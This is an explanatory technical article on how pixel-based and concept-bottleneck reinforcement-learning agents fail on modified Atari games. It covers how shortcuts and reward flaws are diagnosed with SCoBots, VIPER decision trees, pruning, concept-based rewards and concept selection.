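| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
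| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: enemies removed | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
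| Star Gunner: mountains removed | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

IMPALA was the most robust of the six, but even its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that also had human results. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that its training method might explain its advantage. But IMPALA also used a more complex network than the DQN family, so it is hard to separate the effect of the training method from that of the network.

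The researchers picked the 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figure of 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail. The result for Bowling, one of the ten, is also doubtful. Random play scored 63 on the original game, better than five of the six trained agents, so a percentage change from that baseline means little.

### What the people did

The human study tested whether the variants were no harder for people than the original games. Participants recruited online practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a first test, and then played a variant for 15 minutes. Their bonus depended on their scores. The main text gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions for reasons such as technical problems or clearly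 having stopped playing. The paper doesn't explain the figure of 134.

People improved on 13 of the 15 variants, and Delfosse and colleagues count 11 of those improvements as large. People did slightly worse on the Bank Heist variant, which adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse on the Ms. Pac-Man variant, which has a new maze. Their loss on the new maze was 37% by the same formula, compared with 98% for PPO.

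The comparison favours people because they always played the variant last, when they'd had the most practice, and could keep learning as they played it, while the agents could not. The people were also beginners with plenty of room to improve. They averaged 8 in Breakout, compared with 391 for PPO. Some of the agents that "collapsed" still outscored them, such as IMPALA, with 76 against 10 after the recolouring. But practice can't explain why people could still play when several agents scored zero. The study is good evidence that most of these variants are playable without retraining, and weaker evidence about how much easier they are.

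### Fifteen rebuilt games

The October 2026 paper *JAXtari* extends this kind of test to Atari games that its developers rewrote from scratch. They trained pixel-based PPO agents on 15 games, including shooters, mazes, racing and sports, and tested them on each game's ready-made modifications. Scores fell on most of the modifications. In several games, simplifying the game or redrawing its objects without changing how it played was enough to lower scores. The paper also reports that agents found the same shortcuts in rebuilt games, such as Kangaroo, as in the originals.

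The overall result is hard to interpret because the modifications vary widely. One Kangaroo modification penalises the player for punching monkeys, one in Seaquest penalises shooting, and one in Frostbite penalises collecting fish. The agent can't see from the screen that the reward has changed, so if it plays as it learned to, it will lose points, whatever features it relies on. The developers warn that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation and recommend reporting the different kinds separately.

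Training also ran without sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action to make it harder to memorise a sequence of moves. Each game instead began with a random number of idle steps, a weaker safeguard against memorisation. This could have made the agents more brittle than those in the 2025 study, but nobody has compared the two.

### An agent that lost only 7%

Another paper from October 2026, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, seems to contradict these results. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) developed an agent that works from lists of objects and trained a pixel-based PPO agent for comparison. The pixel agent lost only about 7% of its score on ten HackAtari variants. Both papers come largely from the Technical University of Darmstadt and share authors, so a difference between rival groups' methods can't explain the gap.

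The table compares the two PPO agents. A dash means that the 2025 study did not report that variant.

| Game and change | PPO in Derstroff and colleagues | PPO in Delfosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alien: only one egg left | 1,644 → 1,908 | – |
| Amidar: all enemies turned into pigs | 578 → 591 | 1,052 → 1,313 |
| Boxing: players swap positions | 92 → 91 | 99 → 57 |
| Breakout: gravity acts on the ball | 205 → 185 | – |
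| Freeway: cars stopped, "tunnel" version | 32 → 32 | – |
| Frostbite: ice floes rearranged | 285 → 46 | 301 → 9 |
| Kangaroo: random starting floor | 6,188 → 6,006 | – |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 3,907 → 466 | 7,225 → 326 |
| Pong: "hidden enemy" | 17 → 17 | – |
| Space Invaders: left shield removed | 735 → 622 | – |

Only four variants appear in both studies, and the results disagree on just one of them, Boxing. Both agents coped with the pigs in Amidar, and both failed on Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man.

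The Pong variant probably didn't test the pixel agent. HackAtari's documentation describes "hidden enemy" as removing the opponent from the list of objects that object-based agents receive, but doesn't mention removing the opponent from the picture. That would explain why the agent scored 17 both times, whereas pixel-based agents in the earlier NoEnemy tests fell to about the level of random play.

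### Variants, averages, formulas and training length

The two failures in the table barely affect the 7% figure because Derstroff and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This reduces the effect of outliers, but it also hides a failure that affects only a fifth of the games. A plain average of the ten games gives a loss of about 18%.

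They also use a different formula. It measures the share of the score that an agent retains above the lowest score possible, instead of above random play:

$$\varrho = \frac{r_{\text{var}} - r_{\text{min}}}{r_{\text{org}} - r_{\text{min}}}.$$

In most Atari games the lowest possible score is zero and random play scores little more, so the two formulas usually give similar answers. Boxing is an exception, because the lowest possible score is −100 and random play scores about 1. When the PPO agent in the 2025 study fell from 99 to −1, the first formula gave a loss of 102%. The second gives $\varrho = 99/199 \approx 0.50$, a loss of 50% for the same play.

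When the second formula and an interquartile mean across games are applied to the older results for PPO on the 15 variants used in the human study, the loss is still about 80%. The choice of variants, rather than the formula or the averaging, therefore explains most of the difference between 7% and the much larger losses in the 2025 study. Derstroff and colleagues mostly chose variants in which the agent's usual play still works or, for Pong, the picture probably doesn't change.

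Training length might explain part of the rest. Derstroff and colleagues trained for 40 million frames, a fifth as many as Delfosse and colleagues, and their agents were weaker on most of the original games. Longer training could fit an agent more tightly to the positions it usually meets, which might be why the stronger Boxing agent suffered more when the players swapped sides. But the agents in *JAXtari* trained for 10 million steps, which is also 40 million frames, and still lost performance on most modifications, so shorter training is not enough to prevent the problem.

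Derstroff and colleagues also found a much larger failure when they shifted the whole game within the frame. They did this by trimming part of the empty border, which left the objects in the same positions relative to one another. The pixel agent that had lost 7% on the HackAtari variants now lost 88%. Its Pong score fell from 17 to −19, and its Breakout score from 205 to 9. The 7% loss therefore shows only that the agent tolerated most of those ten changes, not that it was robust.

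### How many of the failures involve the background?

The table groups the 32 variants in the 2025 study by what they change, leaving out the two Bowling variants for the reason given earlier. It shows how often PPO lost more than half of its lead over random play in each group.

| What changes | Variants | PPO lost more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | 2 | 0 |
| Layout of mazes or shields | 5 | 3 |
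| Appearance of the player or other objects in play | 7 | 4 |
| Movement, starting positions, rules or points | 16 | 12 |
| **Total** | **30** | **19** |

Some variants could go in more than one row, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Most of the large losses came from changes to how the game works, and none came from changes to the scenery.

Both scenery variants are in Star Gunner. One removes the mountains, and the other stops them changing as the player moves. When the mountains were removed, PPO's performance fell by 47%, just under the threshold, but its scores varied so much between runs that the loss is uncertain. Performance fell by 83% for i-DQN and 7% for M-DQN, and did not fall for IMPALA. Some agents may have relied on the mountains, or the empty landscape may have disrupted them. None of the 32 variants was designed to test whether agents rely on the score, the timer or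 any other on-screen display.

All three large losses from layout were in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze affects how the game is played. An agent that has memorised routes through one maze hasn't learned a general way to play, but the feature it relies on is relevant to the game.

The colour changes leave the right moves unchanged, but they affect objects that the player has to watch. In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red reduced PPO's score from 391 to 4, while with all the bricks red it scored 413. As with the black backgrounds in KAGE-Bench, the original colour never varied in training, so the drop is better explained by the new colour disrupting the agent than by the agent having relied on the old one. The same applies to Derstroff and colleagues' shifted frames, because the game never moved within the frame during training.

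The largest group is the most mixed. It includes LazyEnemy, the best candidate for a shortcut based on a correlated object, and Kangaroo, which is a different kind of failure. The player in Kangaroo is supposed to climb to a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues note that agents prioritize killing enemies over the rescue. The original game awards points for punching monkeys, and the PPO agent scored more than four times as much as a professional games tester. Removing the monkeys removed a real source of reward, which also changed the best action. From a designer's point of view, the agent had learned the wrong task, but it hadn't mistaken an irrelevant feature for a useful one.

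Delfosse and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The scores they report strongly support the broader claim that pixel-based agents often can't handle changes that people handle easily, but scores alone rarely identify a shortcut. A Boxing agent that scores −1 after its player turns red might be following a rule that worked before the change, but a network that can no longer detect its own player would score about the same.

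## How does a concept bottleneck build a policy from named objects and relations?

A concept bottleneck makes an agent's failures easier to diagnose because the network has to base its action on named quantities that a person can check.

### From picture to concepts to label

Researchers were building image classifiers along these lines by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks. Their model has two parts. The first, $g$, turns a picture $x$ into a value for each concept, and the second, $f$, turns those values into a label:

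$$x \xrightarrow{\;g\;} \hat{c} \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \hat{y}.$$

One task in "Concept Bottleneck Models" was to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The paper converted an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for wrong concept values. People must label the concepts in the training pictures, but not in new ones.

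Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- An independent bottleneck trains $g$ to predict the concepts and, separately, trains $f$ on the true concept values.
- A sequential bottleneck trains $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the values that $g$ predicts.
- A joint bottleneck trains both at once to minimise $L_Y + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}$, where $L_Y$ is the error on the label, $L_{C_j}$ is the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

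A person who disagrees with a concept value can overwrite it and have $f$ recompute the label. On the x-rays, which were graded from 0 to 3, replacing two concepts with their true values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with $\lambda$ set to only 0.01, putting in the true values made the predictions slightly worse. During training, that model's concept units had stopped matching the concepts they were named after, and $f$ had learned to use the mismatched values.

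### Birds on swapped backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also ran an early test of whether bottlenecks resist background cues. They cut birds of 200 species out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own type of background, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For testing, the researchers shuffled the background types among the species. The bottleneck models used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

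| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The first column comes from separate models trained on the original photographs. The bottlenecks did a little worse there and clearly better on swapped backgrounds, where they still got about half of the birds wrong.

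Koh and colleagues' explanation is that many species share a concept such as black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, and no single background predicts them well. But the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concept values, and every species had its own background, so the background still determined all 112 values in training. A network could have memorised a list of values for each background and passed it through the bottleneck. Learning what black wings look like is presumably easier than learning 200 lists, but some memorising would help explain why about 7% of concept values were wrong on swapped backgrounds, compared with 3% on ordinary photographs.

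A recent audit found a similar weakness in models trained on the ordinary photographs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the concepts that a human annotator had recorded for each individual photograph. These classifiers identified the species only 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so some of the gap may reflect real details of the bird that the annotators missed. But when the network had to compute its concept scores from small patches of the image, the accuracy they could recover from those scores fell from 72% to 43%, so a score named "curved beak" had apparently included information about the rest of the picture.

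Koh and colleagues warn that the choice of concepts matters too. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested bottlenecks that tell waterbirds from land birds and found that they relied on background concepts when the concept list included them. Models retrained with only the bird concepts performed well when the backgrounds changed.

### Agents with bottlenecks

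The first concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning were for groups of agents. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used them to find out whether agents were cooperating, and reported that agents with concepts performed as well as agents without them. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes the method more fully. Each agent sees a small image of its surroundings, predicts concepts such as its teammate's position, and acts on the predictions. Training adds the concept error to the usual PPO objective, much as in a joint bottleneck.

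In a cooking game, the researchers overwrote all of an agent's predictions about its teammate. Reward collapsed for a pair that had divided the work, but not for a pair that cooked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen. Both pairs could complete the task, so success alone wouldn't have shown which pair was cooperating.

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) trained robots to defend a location by tagging attackers. Its "hard" model chooses actions using only concepts, such as the attackers' positions and strategy. Its "soft" model also has a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that bypass the concepts between input and action.

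The side channel helps when the list of concepts is incomplete. Without concepts for the attackers' position and orientation, the soft model won 51% of simulated two-against-two games and a hard model won 23%. A hard model with the full list won 83%.

The drawback is that nobody can read or correct what goes through the side channel. When Zabounidis and colleagues moved the policies to real robots, correcting the concepts raised the full hard model's win rate from 25% to 95%, while the soft model's fell from 10% to zero. Most of this difference could come from the soft model's lack of position and orientation concepts rather than from its side channel, because the hard model's win rate was only 20% when the researchers corrected just the three concepts it shares with the soft model.

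The side channel is a more basic problem when the goal is to remove shortcuts. In Pong, it could carry the height of the opponent's paddle to the action even if someone deleted that height from the list of concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues reduce the overlap between the side channel and the concepts by training them to be uncorrelated, but they often had to settle for partial decorrelation to keep training stable.

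### The stages of a SCoBot

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues left out the side channel when they designed Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, the agents whose readable policy revealed the Pong shortcut. A SCoBot has two bottlenecks in a row, one for objects and one for the relations between them:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t.$$

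The object extractor, $\omega$, turns the recent frames $s_t$ into a list of objects, $\Omega_t$. Each entry gives the object's type, its current and previous position, and its size, colour and orientation. In most of the experiments, the OCAtari software read this list from the console's memory, so the agents didn't have to detect objects in the frames. A trained detector could replace OCAtari.

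The relation extractor, $\mu$, applies a fixed set of formulas to the objects and produces the relational concepts, $\Gamma_t$. A person chooses the formulas and can add others.

| Relation | What it gives |
|---|---|
| Distance | The gap between two objects, horizontally, vertically or in a straight line |
| Speed and velocity | How far an object moved in one step, without or with its direction |
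| Trajectory | The point on one object's path that is closest to another object |
| Centre | The midpoint between two objects |
| Colour | The name of an object's colour |
| Nearest objects | A filter that keeps only the few objects closest to the player |

The list grows quickly with the number of objects, since three objects form 3 pairs and twenty form 190. With every concept included, training took about 25 hours on Seaquest and under 8 hours on Pong, which has few objects. A pixel-based agent took 11 hours on each game.

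The action selector, $\rho$, starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. PPO trains it in the usual way, except that the network's input is the list of concepts. The trained network is then converted into a decision tree. The concept list can also be shortened or used to build extra rewards, and the resulting agents are called "guided".

This design avoids the drift that affected the joint x-ray model. Reward trains only the action selector, so reward can't change what a concept means, and the concept for the vertical distance from the ball to the paddle still measures that distance. But the selector can still use the wrong concept, as it did in Pong.

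### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

PPO improves a policy by making many small changes to its weights. This doesn't work directly on a decision tree, because its tests are all or nothing, and nudging a threshold usually leaves every action the same. SCoBots therefore learn as networks first. An algorithm called VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, then trains a tree to imitate the network:

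1. The network plays several games, and VIPER stores each state along with the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a sample from the stored states, favouring those where a mistake would be costly, and fits a tree to it.
3. The new tree plays several games. For every state it reaches, VIPER looks up what the network would have done and stores that too.
4. VIPER repeats the second and third steps a set number of times and keeps the best tree.

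The third step matters because an imitator makes mistakes that lead to situations its teacher never got into. A tree that had seen only the network's own games would have no examples of how to recover. An older algorithm, DAgger, already did this, and VIPER's main addition is the weighted sample. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the network expects after action $a$, and $V^*(s)$ is what it expects after its own preferred action, the weight of a state is

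$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a),$$

which is the cost of the worst possible mistake there. A network trained by PPO gives probabilities of actions instead of $Q^*$, so VIPER uses their logarithms. The weight then measures how strongly the network prefers its favourite action to its least favourite. That is only a rough guide to the cost of a mistake, since a network can be very sure of a move that hardly matters.

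Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Pong with a pixel-based DQN as the teacher. VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. The VIPER tree's inputs described only the ball and the player's own paddle, so it won without being able to follow the opponent. This was six years before the SCoBots experiments, and nobody was looking for a shortcut at the time.

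A reader can easily follow one decision through such a tree, but reading the whole tree is much harder because a tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also found that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### One frame of Pong

Here is one invented frame of Pong, with positions in pixels from the top left corner, so a larger second number means lower on the screen. The object extractor returns three moving objects:

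- the ball, at (100, 120), which was at (96, 117) one step earlier
- the player's paddle, at (140, 90)
- the opponent's paddle, at (16, 116), a little behind the ball as usual

The relation extractor turns these into distances and movements. The ball is 40 pixels to the left of the player's paddle and 30 below it, which makes the straight-line distance 50. The ball's velocity is (4, 3), so it is moving right and down at 5 pixels per step. The opponent's paddle is 26 pixels lower than the player's.

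The small network receives these numbers and gives "down" a probability of 0.98, and "up" and "stay" 0.01 each. VIPER weights the frame by ln(0.98/0.01) ≈ 4.6. In another frame, where the ball is moving away and the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the weight is ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.5. VIPER is therefore about ten times as likely to draw the first frame for the tree's training sample.

The finished tree might handle the first frame with two tests. The first checks whether the ball is moving right. It is, so the tree takes the "yes" branch. The second checks whether the ball is more than 6 pixels below the player's paddle. It is 30 pixels below, so the branch ends in "down".

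A tree that had learned the shortcut would instead use its second test to check whether the opponent's paddle is more than 6 pixels below the player's. The gap is 26 pixels, so this branch also ends in "down". The two trees make the same move here and in nearly every other frame of normal play, but anyone who reads the second test can see which object each tree follows.

### Nine games

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues compared SCoBots with pixel-based PPO agents on nine Atari games. Each agent trained on 20 million frames, and the scores are averages over three training runs. The last column shows scores for the same kind of pixel-based agent on an older version of the Atari environment.

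| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel-based PPO | Pixel-based PPO, older version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
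| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

On the newer version, the unguided SCoBots scored higher than the pixel-based agents in seven games, tied in Skiing and scored slightly lower in Freeway. The guided SCoBots also scored higher in seven games, but lower in Boxing and Freeway. The unguided results are the fairer test of the architecture, because the guided agents had hand-picked concepts and, in some games, extra rewards.

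Some of these wins mean little. In Bowling, the unguided agents led by 4 points, but the standard deviation between runs was about 40. In Pong, they led by less than one point. Matching the pixel-based agents was also sometimes easy because those agents played poorly. The guided agents' score of 2,411 in Seaquest is nearly three times the pixel-based score but only 12 on the human-normalised scale. In Skiing, the unguided and pixel-based agents both did worse than random play. Their averages and standard deviations were identical, which suggests that they had settled on the same unhelpful behaviour.

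The last column shows that the pixel-based agents scored about five times as much in Asterix and seventeen times as much in Kangaroo on the older version as on the newer one, well above any SCoBot in the table. SCoBots weren't tested on the older version here, so we can't tell from the table whether they would have improved as much.

The newer version uses sticky actions, but the two set-ups also differed in their rewards. The pixel-based agents trained with clipped rewards on the older version, where any gain counts as +1 and any loss as −1, but with raw points on the newer one, to match the SCoBots. This may have put them at a disadvantage. Asterix and Kangaroo award points by the tens or hundreds, and the pixel-based scores there were 80% and 94% lower than on the older version. The scores differed far less in Boxing, Freeway and Pong, which award only one or two points at a time. Training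 the pixel-based agents with clipped rewards on the newer version would show how much of their weakness came from the rewards.

The comparison suggests that an agent that acts only on named concepts can learn these games about as well as a pixel-based agent trained under the same conditions, at least when the concept-based agent gets nearly perfect information about the objects.

### Taking the relations away

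Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues also removed the relational concepts and gave the action selector only the properties of each object. The neural networks performed clearly worse in one of the nine games, Seaquest, while the decision trees performed worse in six.

A neural network can add and subtract its inputs, so a single unit can compute the ball's height minus the paddle's. A decision tree tests one number at a time. If it is given the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle, it needs one test to decide whether the ball is lower. If it is given only the two heights, it has to divide the paddle's 156-pixel range into strips and test the ball's height separately in each. To be accurate to within 8 pixels, half the paddle's length, it needs ten strips. That takes 9 tests to separate the strips and one test of the ball's height in each, for a total of 19 instead of one. The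 larger tree is also much harder to read, because no single test compares the ball with the paddle.

Concepts also need to carry enough detail for the game. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) builds a bottleneck without named concepts. It sorts a trained network's internal features into 64 clusters and gives the policy only the current state's cluster assignment. On a small Go board, a PPO agent with this bottleneck won 99.1% of its games, about the same as without it. In Breakout, the same method performed no better than chance.

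Pravetz attributes the difference to the way important situations in Go fall naturally into separate types. The number of clusters may also matter, because ten ball positions and ten paddle positions make 100 combinations, even without the ball's direction. SCoBots avoid this limit by passing on positions and distances as numbers.

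## How is a misleading concept found and removed?

Every input to a concept bottleneck's policy has a name, so a person who finds a misleading one can delete it and train the agent again. The repair has five steps:

1. Follow the decision tree through a few positions and note which concept decides each move.
2. Look for a concept that a good player wouldn't need for that move.
3. Change the game so that the concept no longer goes with the right move, and check whether the score falls.
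4. Remove the concept from the agent's input.
5. Train a new agent and test it on the changed game.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues did roughly this in Pong after they had traced one of their agent's moves to the opponent's paddle.

### Why reading the tree isn't enough

A tree can contain a suspicious concept that does no harm. In the part of the Pong tree shown on a poster by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, several tests compare the ball's height with the agent's paddle, and only one compares the two paddles. That one test led to "up" in the position they traced, but a reader can't tell from the tree how often the test decides a move, or whether the agent is using the opponent to aim. The drop in score on the modified games showed that the tree's use of the opponent mattered.

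Reading a policy can also remove the suspicion that it relies on a misleading concept. In the same researchers' decision tree for Skiing, the agent steers right when the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels to its right, as a person would.

### What a person can prune

Pruning can remove four kinds of thing from a SCoBot:

| What goes | Example in Pong |
|---|---|
| An object | The opponent's paddle or the score displays |
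| A property | The colours of all objects |
| A relation | The vertical distance between the two paddles |
| An action | Moving while pressing the fire button, which does the same as moving |

Removing the opponent as an object is safer than removing only one of its relations. In the invented frame from the last section, the ball was at height 120, the opponent's paddle at 116 and the agent's paddle at 90. If someone prunes only the distance between the paddles (26), the agent still receives the distances from the ball to its own paddle (30) and to the opponent's paddle (4), and a neural network can easily subtract one from the other to get 26 back. Removing the opponent as an object also removes all its properties and relations, including its distance from the ball.

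### The Pong repair

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues therefore removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the agents that kept every concept. The standard deviation between runs was nearly 2, so the difference means little, but removing the opponent didn't lower scores much. The new agents also played well when the opponent was invisible.

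The agent still succeeds when the opponent is invisible because its input no longer includes the opponent. The score of 17.5 in ordinary Pong is more informative than this result, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent, because the guided agents' input also excluded colours, orientations and several relations.

Pruning also cut the training time by about two hours in Pong and sixteen in Seaquest.

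### Editing the policy without retraining

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) repaired a Pong agent without retraining it in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, INTERPRETER, turns a trained network into a short Python program of if-statements. Each test compares one number, or the difference between two, with a threshold. The Pong program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six tests, and the researchers replaced it with the ball's vertical position. The edited program played ordinary Pong about as well as before. It also no longer did worse on LazyEnemy, where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

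The swap probably worked because the two heights are nearly equal in ordinary play, so a threshold learned for one also suits the other. The same correlation had caused the shortcut. A timer would be harder to remove, because no other quantity on the screen could replace it in the same test. The method also needs a program short enough for someone to find every line that uses the wrong object.

### What pruning can cost

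In Boxing, the guided agents averaged 69.0, compared with 97.1 for the unguided ones. The standard deviations were 10.9 and 2.2, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Boxing was the only one of the nine games in which the researchers removed the objects' previous positions, and they removed speed and velocity too. The agent could still tell where its opponent was but probably not which way the opponent was moving. This is a likely cause of the drop, but nobody has put the previous positions back to check.

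Tennis may be another case. The unguided agents averaged 2.4, while the guided ones scored 0.0 in every run, which suggests that neither player was scoring. In Seaquest, by contrast, the guided agents scored more than twice as much as the unguided ones.

Deleting a misleading concept removes a shortcut, but the person choosing what to delete has to know what the game requires. If they delete a useful concept, the agent cannot tell apart situations that need different moves.

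### Rewards built from concepts

Concepts can also supply extra reward. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues add up the relational concepts $g$ in the current list $\Gamma_t$, each multiplied by a weight $\alpha_g$ that a person chooses:

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_g\, g.$$

The agent receives this reward on top of the game's own. A positive weight encourages a large value and a negative weight discourages it. For example, if the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle has a weight of −0.01, a distance of 30 pixels lowers the agent's reward by 0.3.

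The researchers tried a reward for staying near the ball in Pong, where a beginner rarely wins a point. An agent playing at random needed about 2,230 steps to win one. With the extra reward, an agent just starting to learn hit a winning shot about every 820 steps. They also observed that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent. This makes sense because the opponent's paddle lags a few pixels behind the ball, so an agent that copies it may still return the ball but loses a little reward at every step.

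#### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, agents punched monkeys for points instead of climbing to the baby kangaroo. One path in the decision tree ends in a punch when a monkey is less than 7 pixels away.

The researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey. Their code rewards movement to the right on the lowest floor, to the left on the next, and so on, plus one point for every 5 pixels climbed. The guided agents completed the level every time, while the pixel-based and unguided agents didn't complete it.

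This reward specifies the route as well as the goal, so it would steer the agent the wrong way if the ladders were on the other side. The researchers also removed ten of the game's 18 actions, including every action that combines a direction with a punch, so the extra reward may not account for all of the improvement.

#### Skiing

In Skiing, the player loses between 3 and 7 points at each step for the time taken, and the reward for passing between pairs of flags comes only at the end. This makes it very hard for an agent to learn which earlier moves earned that reward.

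The first extra reward depended on the horizontal distances to the next two flags, and it taught the agent to stop between them. If the flags are at positions 60 and 92, the two distances add up to 32 anywhere between them and to 68 at position 110. An agent that stands still between the flags keeps the lowest possible total indefinitely, while skiing on would bring up a new pair that might be off to one side.

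They fixed this by adding a reward for downhill speed, $v_y$. The version in the main part of their paper also uses the change in distance instead of the distance itself:

$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(D_{i,t-1} - D_{i,t}\right) + v_y,$$

where $D_{i,t}$ is the distance to flag $i$ at step $t$. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order but describes the term as a reward for progress.) Standing still now earns nothing. The guided agents averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for the human reference. That is about 83 on the human-normalised scale.

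#### Faults of the reward

None of these agents was misled by a spurious feature. In Kangaroo, the distance to a monkey determines when a punch earns points, so pruning that feature would only make the agent worse at collecting the reward. The same is true of the skier, whose position between the flags earned the extra reward.

One way to distinguish the two faults is to imagine an agent that knows the game perfectly and collects as much reward as possible. In Pong, this agent would follow the ball, so an agent that follows the opponent has learned a shortcut. In Kangaroo, it would still punch monkeys if that earned more reward, in which case the designer has to change the reward. Skiing's original reward has a different fault. The perfect agent would ski properly, but the reward comes too late for an agent that is still learning to make much use of it.

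A person can also override the reward by editing the policy. Seaquest awards points for shooting enemies but none for rescuing an individual diver, so agents tend not to bring divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of a Seaquest program to send the submarine up once it had a diver. The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

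### Can a program choose the concepts?

All of these repairs depend on someone who knows the game. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes a way to automate the choice of concepts, called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS). DRS selects a fixed number of concepts from a bank of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the ball is above the middle of the screen". It aims to choose them so that two states with the same answers need the same action.

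DRS measures how different two states are by their Q-values. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference for any action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a \left|Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s',a)\right|.$$

A set of concepts $g$ merges two states if it gives the same answers for both. Its abstraction error is the largest Q-distance between any two states that it merges:

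$$\epsilon(g) = \max_{s,s'\,:\,g(s)=g(s')} D_{s,s'}.$$

Raman and colleagues give an example with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. At each step the agent can stay or move to a neighbour, and it gets a reward of 1 if it starts the step in state 1 or 3. It can use only one concept. With "the number is even", it can learn to stay on odd numbers and move off even ones, and its average total reward is 9.5. With "the number is divisible by 3", it can't tell state 1, where it should stay, from states 2 and 4, where it should move, and the average falls to 9.1.

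These totals match a discount factor of 0.9. With that factor, staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so the second concept has an abstraction error of 1.9. The first has an error of zero because the states it merges are equivalent.

#### What the bound guarantees

If $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable total reward from state $s$ and $V_g(s)$ is the total for the best policy that uses only the concepts in $g$, then

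$$V^*(s) - V_g(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon(g)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved this kind of bound in three steps:

1. Merging states whose Q-values differ by at most $\epsilon$ changes the apparent value of an action by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
2. The agent may overrate one action by that amount and underrate another, so the action it picks can be up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best.
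3. It can make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

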